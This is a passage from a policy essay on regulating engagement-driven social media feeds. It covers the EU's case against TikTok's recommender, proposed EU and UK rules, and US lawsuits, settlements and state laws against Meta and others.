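TikTok had some safeguards already. It uses what it calls dispersion to mix other subjects into a repetitive feed, and it lets users refresh the feed or tap "not interested". According to Martin, the Commission found that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing helped only briefly and that "not interested" stopped working after a while. It wants TikTok to make four changes, which Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) lists:

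- rely more on what users explicitly say they prefer
- stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations
- make user controls easier to find and use
- test the algorithm regularly

TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted the platform's architecture. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) quotes the company as saying it gives users "direct and intuitive control". TikTok hasn't said publicly which statements are wrong, so outsiders can't yet test its denial.

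TikTok could be fined in 2027. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, puts the maximum at around €10 billion, based on the turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. That is a thousand times the cap the Dutch appeal court set on Meta's penalties, and more than the profit from many design choices.

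### Taking viewing time out of the ranking

The demand about viewing time is the most specific one a regulator has made about a feed's objective. TikTok's leaked formula had a separate term for viewing time. In an invented example, a like is worth 1, each second of viewing is worth 0.01, and the model makes these predictions for two videos.

| | Chance of a like | Expected viewing | Score with viewing time | Score without it |
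|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dieting video | 4% | 30 seconds | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Hiking video | 10% | 15 seconds | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The dieting video ranks higher only when viewing time counts toward the score. But removing viewing time from the score wouldn't remove it from the system, because the model also takes the user's history as input. If that history records how long someone watched each dieting video, the model can use it to predict that they will like the next one. Regulators therefore have to specify whether a rule covers the score, the history or both. If it covers only the score, a platform could comply and still serve much the same feed.

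Outsiders could check the broader version without seeing any code. They would create pairs of new accounts that behave identically, except that one lingers on dieting videos and the other skips them. If TikTok ignored viewing time, the two feeds should differ no more than those of two accounts that behaved alike. In the January 2026 test, accounts that lingered on mental health videos saw roughly four times as many as accounts that skipped them. If TikTok made the change, that ratio should fall close to one.

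It is less clear whether users would be better off. People react openly to few of the videos they see, so a feed that didn't use viewing time would have very little information about someone who watches without tapping anything, and might show them whatever is popular. Likes can also lead users into a rabbit hole. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out that people sometimes like or share a video because they think the subject deserves attention, not because they want to see more of it. The Commission's other request, to rely more on explicit preferences, deals with this better, though it depends on users saying what they want.

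### How TikTok rated its own risk

TikTok's 2025 risk report discusses the problem under the name "Concentrated Content". *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the report in detail. TikTok accepts that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their wellbeing even if every video is within the rules.

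The report then gives a single set of ratings to the broad category "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges, extended use and comparing oneself with others. It rates the severity of harm as "Medium-High" and its probability as "Likely". Together these give an inherent risk of "Medium-High", which is the risk before any safeguards. The residual risk, after safeguards, is "Medium".

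A shared rating can hide changes in the individual risks it covers. If TikTok became much better at catching dangerous challenges while runs of dieting videos got longer, the category might still be rated "Medium". The same rating also covers both adults and minors. For adults, the report attributes the risk to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", although Article 34 specifically requires TikTok to consider the design of its recommender.

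The bigger fault is that TikTok supports its "Medium" partly with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, while dispersion works on videos that TikTok doesn't remove. As Isola puts it, removal data can't show whether a user is still getting a fifth video on the same theme. Removals might double because TikTok's detection improved or because people uploaded twice as many banned videos, and neither would affect a run of permitted ones.

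The report also doesn't say how much repetition TikTok allows under dispersion, only that TikTok "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". It measures TikTok's user tools by how many people use them, which isn't evidence that the tools work, since millions of people could tap "not interested" and still see the same videos.

| Claim | Evidence TikTok gives | Evidence that would test it |
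|---|---|---|
| Dispersion breaks up harmful runs | Removals of videos that break the rules | Share of users who get long same-theme runs, with and without dispersion |
| User tools change the feed | How many people use the tools | How often a theme returns in the weeks after someone uses one |
| The residual risk is "Medium" | One rating for a broad category | Separate results for each danger, and for minors and adults |

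### A test of whether dispersion works

To produce the first kind of evidence, TikTok would need to define a long run. It might count someone as affected if at least 20 of any 50 consecutive videos in a week concerned the same sensitive theme. It would then switch dispersion on for one random group and off for another, and compare the share of people affected in each.

Suppose 4% of people without dispersion get such a run, and TikTok wants to be able to detect a fall to 3%. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

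n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.04 and 0.03. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (its power). The result is

n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 5,300

TikTok therefore needs about 5,300 people in each group, or about 22,600 to detect a smaller fall, from 4% to 3.5%. Both numbers are small for a service that the Commission says reaches 170 million people in the EU. One percentage point of that total is 1.7 million people. To study teenagers separately, TikTok would need 5,300 teenagers in each group, which it could also find easily.

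TikTok may already have the kind of evidence missing from the risk report. Martin cites a Bloomberg report about an internal TikTok review, which found that the company had kept about 10% of its users in a control group without design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The control group included Chase Nasca, an American who died by suicide in 2022, aged 16. His feed had included many videos about sadness and suicide. A single case can't show whether the changes would have saved him, but comparing the control group with everyone else would provide the kind of evidence the report lacks.

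A company that needs 5,300 people for a test has no good reason to put a tenth of its users in a control group without the safeguard. It should keep the group small, end the test as soon as the result is clear, and restore the safeguard at once for anyone who starts getting long runs. It could also compare two strengths of dispersion, so that nobody goes without protection.

A fall from 4% to 3% would show that dispersion has an effect, but someone would still have to decide whether 3% is acceptable, and the DSA's word "effective" doesn't settle that. TikTok could reasonably argue that a rule against all long runs would make the feed worse for people who want advice on depression, and the regulator would have to respond to that argument.

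### What auditors and researchers can add

The audits required by Article 37 are meant to catch weak evidence like TikTok's before a regulator has to. The auditor must not have done related consulting work for the platform in the previous year, and its fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

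The platforms published the first audits in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work, with EY auditing Meta and Google and KPMG auditing TikTok. These firms are good at confirming that a process exists and that people follow it. For example, an auditor can establish that TikTok counted its removals correctly and that a senior manager signed off the risk rating. But a report can pass both checks even if its evidence is irrelevant to its conclusion. The platform also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid embarrassing it, though the same is true of audits of company accounts.

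An audit would be more useful if the auditor ran its own experiments or test accounts instead of reviewing ones the platform selected. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie notes that the Commission hasn't said what its "regular tests" of TikTok's algorithm should involve, and recommends an independent audit with published results. The dispersion test would be a good first test, since its method can be described on one page.

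Article 40 gives outside researchers two ways to get data from platforms. They can ask for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, if they are independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks. Since 29 October 2025 they can also apply for internal data through a national regulator, which vets them and sends approved requests to the platform. The platform can object if sharing the data would reveal trade secrets or create security problems. Internal data could in principle include what data donation can't provide, such as which videos TikTok considered but did not show, or how long runs of videos on the same theme last across all its users.

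Platforms have resisted even the first route. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta made researchers go through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, in a ruling that Peers identifies as its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. One of the three breaches was that X's terms barred qualified researchers from collecting its public data. The others were an inadequate archive of advertisements and the sale of blue check marks that made accounts look verified when X had not properly checked who ran them. X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

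None of the three breaches concerned what X's feed maximizes. They were easier to prove because the Commission could read the terms and try the archive. Even so, the case took nearly two years. The Commission is examining X's recommender in a separate part of the investigation, which it extended in January 2026 to cover the switch to a system based on Grok.

The part of the fine about data may still help researchers scrutinise feeds more than its size suggests. They can't properly test whether X's model favours right-wing accounts while X treats collecting public posts as a breach of contract. However, a fine doesn't by itself give them access to the data, and a platform can comply slowly.

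### Two proposals that are not yet law

In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed two more specific laws. Neither is in force, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can still amend or reject both.

The first is the EU KIDS Act, which the European Commission published on 17 September 2026. The *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would make 15 the common age across the EU at which children can open social media accounts on their own. Children under 13 generally couldn't have accounts, and those aged 13 and 14 could have only a restricted "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises.

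In *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, Galissaire (2026) explains that Article 9 of the proposal would also stop social media and video platforms from using designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. Article 9 names autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull children back to the app, rewards for posting, and features that make them lose benefits if they don't return. A regulator can check for most of these by opening the app, which is easier than judging whether a platform assessed its risks well.

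Martin reports that the act would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, and that officials took the idea directly from their TikTok investigation. Because the rule would prohibit only sole reliance, Meta could say that it already complies, since Facebook's feed includes a prediction of whether users would say in a survey that a post was worth their time. In the formula for combining engagement with stated wishes, any value of w above zero would technically be enough, even one too small to change the order of a single feed.

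Lawmakers could close this gap by regulating the effect of a signal instead of its presence. A platform could rank the same videos twice for a sample of children, with and without the non-engagement signals, and report how many of the top 50 differ. If only one does, the feed still relies almost entirely on engagement. A rule could set a minimum number of differences, but platforms would then also have to show that the extra signals improve the feed, since random noise would change the order too.

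These protections would apply to every user unless the platform had established that the person was over 18. An adult who refused an age check would therefore get the feed designed for children. Some might prefer it, but others would have to give up some privacy to keep the ranking they have now.

The second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act of 11 November 2026, is a consumer law that covers far more than feeds. It would ban deceptive or manipulative online interfaces for all traders, while the DSA's similar ban covers only platforms. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles itself, and a start date 12 months after the law enters into force. The proposal would also forbid advertisers to use profiling to target people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, though platforms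 already under the DSA's equivalent ban would be exempt.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) identify addictive design as one of the proposal's main subjects. Two days before the proposal was published, Isola expected it to make traders offer accessible and effective controls for disabling features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. That would give adults a weaker form of a protection the KIDS Act reserves for children, because the features would stay on until users turned them off.

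The Commission dismissed TikTok's screen-time tools in its case against the company because people could easily ignore them, which suggests that a switch may achieve little. But most people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment used an optional limit once they had help setting it up. A law that required platforms to offer every user the choice once, in neutral words, would probably do more than one that only required a switch to exist.

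The proposal would make compliance easier to check because any breach of its new chapter on digital fairness would count as unfair in itself, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove that a design had distorted people's decisions. Sibony and colleagues also welcome a power for the Commission to update parts of the law without new legislation, and they want it to cover the whole list of banned practices. Some such power seems necessary, because the EU takes years to change its laws and platforms change their designs in weeks. But it also lets the Commission ban more practices with less debate, which is a reason to limit it to interface features and exclude content.

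### Britain's narrower duties

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 also relies on risk assessments, but it is much more specific about which content platforms must deal with. Under codes that took effect in July 2025, platforms whose recommenders pose a medium or high risk to children must keep pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. They must also make some other kinds, such as violent content, less prominent. A company that follows the codes counts as complying. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies that do not comply up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

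Test accounts registered to children can check much of this, since listed content either appears or doesn't. Runs of permitted videos are harder to deal with. The act's definition of harm includes content that an algorithm repeatedly shows people, but a rule built around kinds of content covers a long run of "what I eat in a day" videos less well than a rule about repetition would. The British duties are narrower still for adults. Before the act passed, the government dropped its plan to make platforms address content that is lawful but harmful to adults, largely because critics feared it would restrict free speech.

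Under Ofcom's code on illegal content, some platforms that already test changes to their recommenders must also measure whether a change would expose people to more illegal content. This adds little work because the experiment is already running, and it gives engineers a safety figure when they decide whether to launch the change. The EU could copy this requirement and also ask platforms to measure the share of users who get long runs of recommendations on the same theme.

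### Vague duties, slow cases and lawful speech

Critics of the DSA have a point when they say that no platform can know in advance what would count as "effective" mitigation of a risk to "civic discourse" or "mental well-being". TikTok identified rabbit holes, introduced dispersion and published a rating. More than two and a half years into an investigation, the Commission told it that this wasn't enough. A clearer duty might limit long runs of same-theme recommendations to no more than 3% of users under 18 in any month, and define "long" and "theme".

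Exact rules have a weakness too, because a platform could stay just under the limit, for example at 19 videos out of 50. Lawmakers also can't list every danger before it appears, which is the best reason for having general duties. General duties and exact rules can work together. If TikTok offers commitments, the Commission could accept only those that include a measure, a target and outside testing. Other platforms would then know roughly what "effective" means.

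Self-assessment is a weakness because a platform has little reason to discover that its most profitable feature is dangerous. The European Commission's preliminary findings of 3 December 2026 about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram show how little an annual report can achieve alone. The Commission complains that Meta identified the risk but that it "remained largely unchanged" over the company's first four yearly assessments (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still contest this. The reports were still useful to the regulator, because they show in Meta's own words that it knew of the risk. TikTok's report likewise shows that TikTok knew of the risk from concentrated content.

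The consumer group BEUC supports the Digital Services Act (DSA) but complained in *Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok under the DSA* (2026) that enforcement "remains slow". By 6 November, the TikTok case had run for 991 days without a final decision on the feed. The Commission has been investigating rabbit holes on Instagram since May 2024 and has not yet issued findings on them.

The Commission can act faster. In April 2024 it threatened to suspend a scheme in the TikTok Lite app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok stopped the scheme in the EU two days later, and by August had made a binding commitment not to bring it back. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie argues that the Commission could use the same power to impose interim measures now if it believes users face serious harm. But a reward scheme was simpler to suspend than a ranking system, and it would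 be risky to order the immediate removal of viewing time from a feed's ranking before the company has had a chance to answer the evidence.

The objection about speech comes mostly from the United States. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that allies of President Trump in Congress described the Commission's "punitive actions" as a pretext for curbing political speech. In December 2025 the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped create the DSA, from entering the country, along with four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

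This is an unconvincing description of the TikTok case. Officials stressed that they weren't asking TikTok to remove anything, and none of the four changes they want favours one opinion over another. Ignoring viewing time would affect a run of socialist videos and a run of nationalist ones in the same way. Dispersion is less neutral, because someone has to decide which lawful subjects count as sensitive, and a platform worried about a fine may well include too many. If it did, support groups for people with depression would be among the first to lose their audience.

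The duty to reduce risks to civic discourse is more troubling. In the experiment on X, switching on the algorithmic feed moved some people's policy priorities towards those of Republicans. To treat a similar result in Europe as a systemic risk, the Commission would have to decide that the shift was harmful, and about half the electorate might disagree. It could instead require each very large platform to publish how often its feed shows posts from each party, compared with a chronological feed, and let voters judge the figures.

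## Using lawsuits and state laws in the United States

No American regulator has powers over feeds comparable to those the Digital Services Act gives the European Commission. Most pressure on platforms comes from injured users, state attorneys general and state legislatures, usually on behalf of children. All of them face two legal barriers. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields platforms from liability for what other people post. The First Amendment limits government interference with speech, and platforms argue that ranking posts is a form of speech.

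### Liability for other people's posts

Section 230 bars courts from treating a platform as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a user libels someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Meta. The statute doesn't mention ranking, so judges have to decide whether a complaint about a recommendation is about the post or about something the platform did.

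In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit considered the death of Nylah Anderson, aged ten. She died after trying the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, from a video that TikTok had recommended to her. The court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expressive activity, and that Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for other people's expression. It left open whether Section 230 would apply if a child found such a video by searching.

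The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The white supremacist Dylann Roof murdered M.P.'s father and eight other people at a church in Charleston in 2015. M.P. argued that Facebook's ranking had helped radicalize Roof by showing him racist material. The court ruled that Section 230 barred her claim, because selecting and arranging other people's material is what publishers do, whether they use an editor or an algorithm.

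Both courts compared ranking to editing but drew different conclusions. The Fourth Circuit's reading fits the word "publisher" better. Under the Third Circuit's reading, companies are responsible for their own choices, but every ranked feed involves such choices, so Section 230 could be left with little to protect on a modern platform. In August 2026, a New Mexico state judge found that there was still no binding authority on the point and followed *Anderson*.

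### Ranking as protected speech

The leading First Amendment case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged Florida and Texas laws that limited platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority also said that when Facebook or YouTube applies its own content standards to its main feed, it makes an editorial choice that the First Amendment protects. A state can't override that choice to correct what it considers an unbalanced mix of opinions. This probably rules out an American law requiring platforms to favour particular viewpoints, and a law requiring bridging-based ranking would be at serious risk of being struck down.

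The majority said it was not addressing feeds that "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned whether using an algorithm just to show each user what it predicts they will like counts as expression. So a feed that only maximizes engagement might have less First Amendment protection than one that also demotes hateful posts.

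Real feeds combine behavioural ranking with content standards. X ranks posts by predicted behaviour, but its engineers choose the weights and its filters remove violent material. If one content standard is enough to protect a whole feed, the exception covers almost no feeds. If courts examine each part separately, a state might be able to restrict the use of a child's viewing history without regulating the content standards, which is roughly what California and New York have tried to do.

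The First Amendment and Section 230 defences can also undermine each other. When a platform claims that its ranking is its own speech, it makes the same argument the Third Circuit uses to deny Section 230 immunity. A platform can rely on both defences in the Fourth Circuit.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had negligently designed their platforms, and that this had harmed a 20-year-old woman who had used both since childhood. The court identified her as KGM, or Kaley. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, assigning 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $0.9 million against YouTube, bringing the totals to $4.2 million and $1.8 million. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins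 Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

Her lawyers got past Section 230 by suing over design. An important precedent was *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit let parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash sue over a Snapchat filter that showed a user's speed. The filter was Snapchat's own, and the danger didn't depend on what anyone posted. Judge Carolyn Kuhl applied similar reasoning in 2023 when she let the Los Angeles negligence claims go ahead, because the features allegedly caused harm regardless of what users watched.

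At the trial, Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which they said led to longer and less intentional use. A platform can turn off autoplay without judging the content of any post. Ranking is a harder case because changing a ranking weight affects which posts people see, even though it doesn't require judging their content either. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the parallel federal cases, considered the disputed features one by one. She allowed claims about weak parental controls and age checks but held that Section 230 barred claims about using algorithms to promote addictive engagement.

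The Los Angeles jury found fault with each platform's design as a whole and did not say how much of the harm came from ranking, so the verdict is not a ruling that ranking for engagement is negligent. Ranking was still relevant, because the recommender chooses which video autoplay starts next and picks one the user is likely to keep watching. Users would presumably find it much easier to stop watching if the videos were chosen at random.

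Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict in June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports, and both companies appealed in July. YouTube had argued at the trial that it isn't a social media platform. Meta's main reply, described in Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, is that Kaley was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms. This argument has some merit, because nobody would scroll for hours without content. But if it defeats the claim, almost every platform feature becomes immune, since few features could hold anyone's attention without posts.

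### New Mexico's nuisance ruling

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million. The New Mexico Department of Justice based this case on deception, alleging that Meta had called its platforms safe for children despite repeated warnings from its own employees. It also alleged that Meta's recommendations had steered child accounts towards sexual material and predatory adults.

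The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains how the jury calculated the penalty. Jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in the state had used the platforms because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks, or would not have used the platforms if it had. They found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each.

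Deception claims largely avoid Section 230 because the misleading statements are the company's own. However, a company can correct a deception by telling the truth, so Meta could have published a frank warning without changing any of its ranking weights.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category for things that harm a whole community. He repeatedly compared Meta to a polluting factory. On 6 August he ruled that the platforms were a nuisance "because their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers. He criticized the objective directly, which the Los Angeles jury did not do in its verdict.

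He relied partly on Meta's internal documents. One from June 2019 reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. A 2020 presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. In 2022 Meta found that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use.

Meta objected that many things affect teenagers' mental health and that New Mexico's teenagers use other platforms more. The judge agreed with both points but held that anyone who contributes substantially to a nuisance must help to end it. A court can reach that conclusion without knowing how large the contribution is. This helps the state, because long-term studies of adolescents still conflict.

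The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. He also ordered it to restrict notifications, hide like counts by default and cap under-18s' combined use of Facebook and Instagram at 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. But he ordered no change to the ranking algorithms. He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and thought granting them would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230.

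The judge did not order changes to autoplay or infinite scroll either, although he found that they helped make the platforms compelling. This was partly because Meta was the only company in court, and its rivals would have kept both features. A more exact request, such as a limit on the share of teenagers who get long runs of videos on one theme, might have resolved his complaint about vagueness, but it would not have resolved his other objections.

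Meta threatened to pull its services from the state before the second trial, according to *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* (Gioino, 2026). Meta is now challenging both awards. News From The States reports that the attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the ruling historic but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do.

New Mexico has since won a far larger sum in a separate case about what Meta told Facebook users on subjects such as privacy, misinformation and hate speech. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that jurors counted 43,899,720 violations, for which the maximum penalty would have been $219 billion. On 21 October a judge set the penalty at $25 billion, or about $570 per violation, with the total growing by 15% a year. That is more than 4,000 times the total Los Angeles award, mainly because the law multiplies a penalty by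 the number of violations. The penalty is for Meta's statements, so its size doesn't make the feed's objective any easier to regulate.

### The settlement with 47 states

The case with the greatest effect on feeds ended before a verdict. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial against Meta in federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026, accusing it of driving compulsive use by children and misleading families about the risks. A week earlier, the Ninth Circuit had dismissed Meta's appeal based on Section 230 and refused to stop the trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026).

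On 26 August Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports. The judge approved the main agreement the same day, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). The payments run over ten years. If Meta spreads them evenly, it will pay about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of the $201 billion in revenue that PBS gives for 2025.

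The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms, and the privacy group EPIC adds details about autoplay, parents' powers and the audit. The terms go further than New Mexico's order in several places.

| Subject | New Mexico's order | Settlement with 47 states |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications to under-18s | Off at night and in school hours, with exceptions for messages and urgent alerts | Off by default at the same times |
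| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Autoplay | No change | Teenagers can turn it off, and parents can make that the default |
| Personalized ranking | No change | Teenagers can switch to a chronological feed, and parents can make that the default |
| Oversight | Two reports a year from Meta, and no monitor | An independent auditor for five years |

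People disagree about how much the agreement changes. Fortune (2026) describes curbs on infinite scroll and autoplay as its core, while a critic quoted by Techopedia calls it a major win for Meta because the features that the states called harmful largely survive. The critic seems closer to the truth, at least on autoplay and ranking, because both stay on until a teenager or parent switches them off. Most of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' sample had kept the default feed, and teenagers may well keep their defaults too.

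Meta presents the agreement as a new standard for the industry. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said that the framework "will only work if all our peers join us", Daily Journal reports. Under the agreement, if other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit for Meta's teenage users falls from two hours to one and the overnight block grows from six hours to nine. Making the stricter limits depend on rivals is a sensible answer to the problem that worried the New Mexico judge. But those rivals have little reason to agree unless they also face lawsuits, and Fortune notes that the settlement creates no legal precedent against them.

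### State laws on personalized feeds

California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both signed in 2024, bar platforms from giving a child an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers feeds that select or order users' posts based on information about the viewer or their device. Children can still search and see posts from accounts they follow. A feed that ranks posts by overall popularity would also be legal, since it needs no personal information.

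These laws regulate the inputs to the ranking but not its objective. A platform could still maximize engagement for children, but only with a system that uses no information about the individual child. This would interrupt the process behind rabbit holes, in which lingering on one video leads to more like it, but a feed based on popularity could still show children many harmful videos.

As written, SB 976 applies first to users a platform knows to be children and, from 1 January 2027, to everyone the platform hasn't reasonably determined to be an adult. NetChoice challenged the law, and in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to block the feed restrictions. It reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how that feed works, which NetChoice, as a trade group, couldn't establish for all its members together. The court did block a rule that would have hidden like counts from children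 by default, but a year later Meta agreed, in its settlement with the states, to stop showing like counts to teenagers.

Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, companies could still bring their own cases. Meta (2025) sued that November, arguing that the feed restrictions violate the First Amendment. Meta notes in its complaint that SB 976 itself describes social media as "an important tool for communication and information sharing". The case depends on the question that *Moody* left open, and Meta's chances depend on how far it can show that its feeds apply its own standards as well as following users' behaviour.

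New York's act takes effect 180 days after the state attorney general completes the rules for it. The rules her office proposed in September 2025 deal mostly with how platforms should determine a user's age and get a parent's consent. Platforms that break the law face penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, the same maximum that led to large penalties in New Mexico.

Many of the safeguards in Meta's settlement resemble those in state laws that companies are contesting in court, according to Law360's *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act*. Two federal bills deal directly with recommendation algorithms. The Kids Off Social Media Act would ban personalized recommendations to anyone under 17. The Algorithm Accountability Act would amend Section 230 to require large platforms to take reasonable care that their recommendation algorithms don't cause foreseeable injury or death,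 and would let victims sue. It would in effect resolve the conflict between *Anderson* and *M.P.* in favour of plaintiffs like Anderson's mother, at least for physical harm. Senators introduced both bills in the Congress that ends on 3 January 2027, and the bills will lapse if they haven't passed by then.

### Liability compared with regulation

Lawsuits are a good way to uncover evidence, because a company in court has to hand over relevant documents even when they hurt its case, while it can choose what to include in a risk report. New Mexico learned from such documents that Instagram had been recommending teenagers to groomers. Lawsuits can also compensate people for past harm, as Kaley's did, whereas fines under the Digital Services Act don't go to the users who were harmed.

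A lawsuit can move faster than a regulator. New Mexico's case took 975 days from the complaint to the August judgment, slightly less than the European Commission had already spent on its unfinished TikTok case by November. But somebody normally has to be hurt before anyone can sue, while a regulator can require a test before a platform launches a feature.

Damages can also deter companies, though perhaps less than one would expect from the headlines. If 2,000 people sued Meta, a third of them won, and each winner got the $4.2 million that Meta owes Kaley, the total would be $2.8 billion, or about five days of Meta's 2025 revenue. States can claim much larger penalties. But these apply more readily to deception than to ranking, so their main effect may be to make companies more careful about what they say. A company's lawyers may well advise it to study its feed's effects less, or to put less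 in writing.

A verdict also gives engineers very little guidance. After the Los Angeles verdict, Meta knows that a jury considered Instagram's design negligent, but not whether the design would have been acceptable without autoplay or with half the weight on viewing time. Another jury could hear the same evidence and disagree. The judge in New Mexico had months of evidence and a clear view that optimizing engagement was harming teenagers, but still concluded that rules for the whole industry had to come from legislatures or regulators.

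American legislatures have less freedom than European ones to write those rules, because even a duty to publish information can violate the First Amendment. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A law that required every large platform to report how long teenagers spend on its feed at night, or how many of them see long runs of content on one theme, would probably have a better chance in court if it let each platform decide what to show. When a state next asks a judge for an "objective and measurable" order, such figures would also help the judge.
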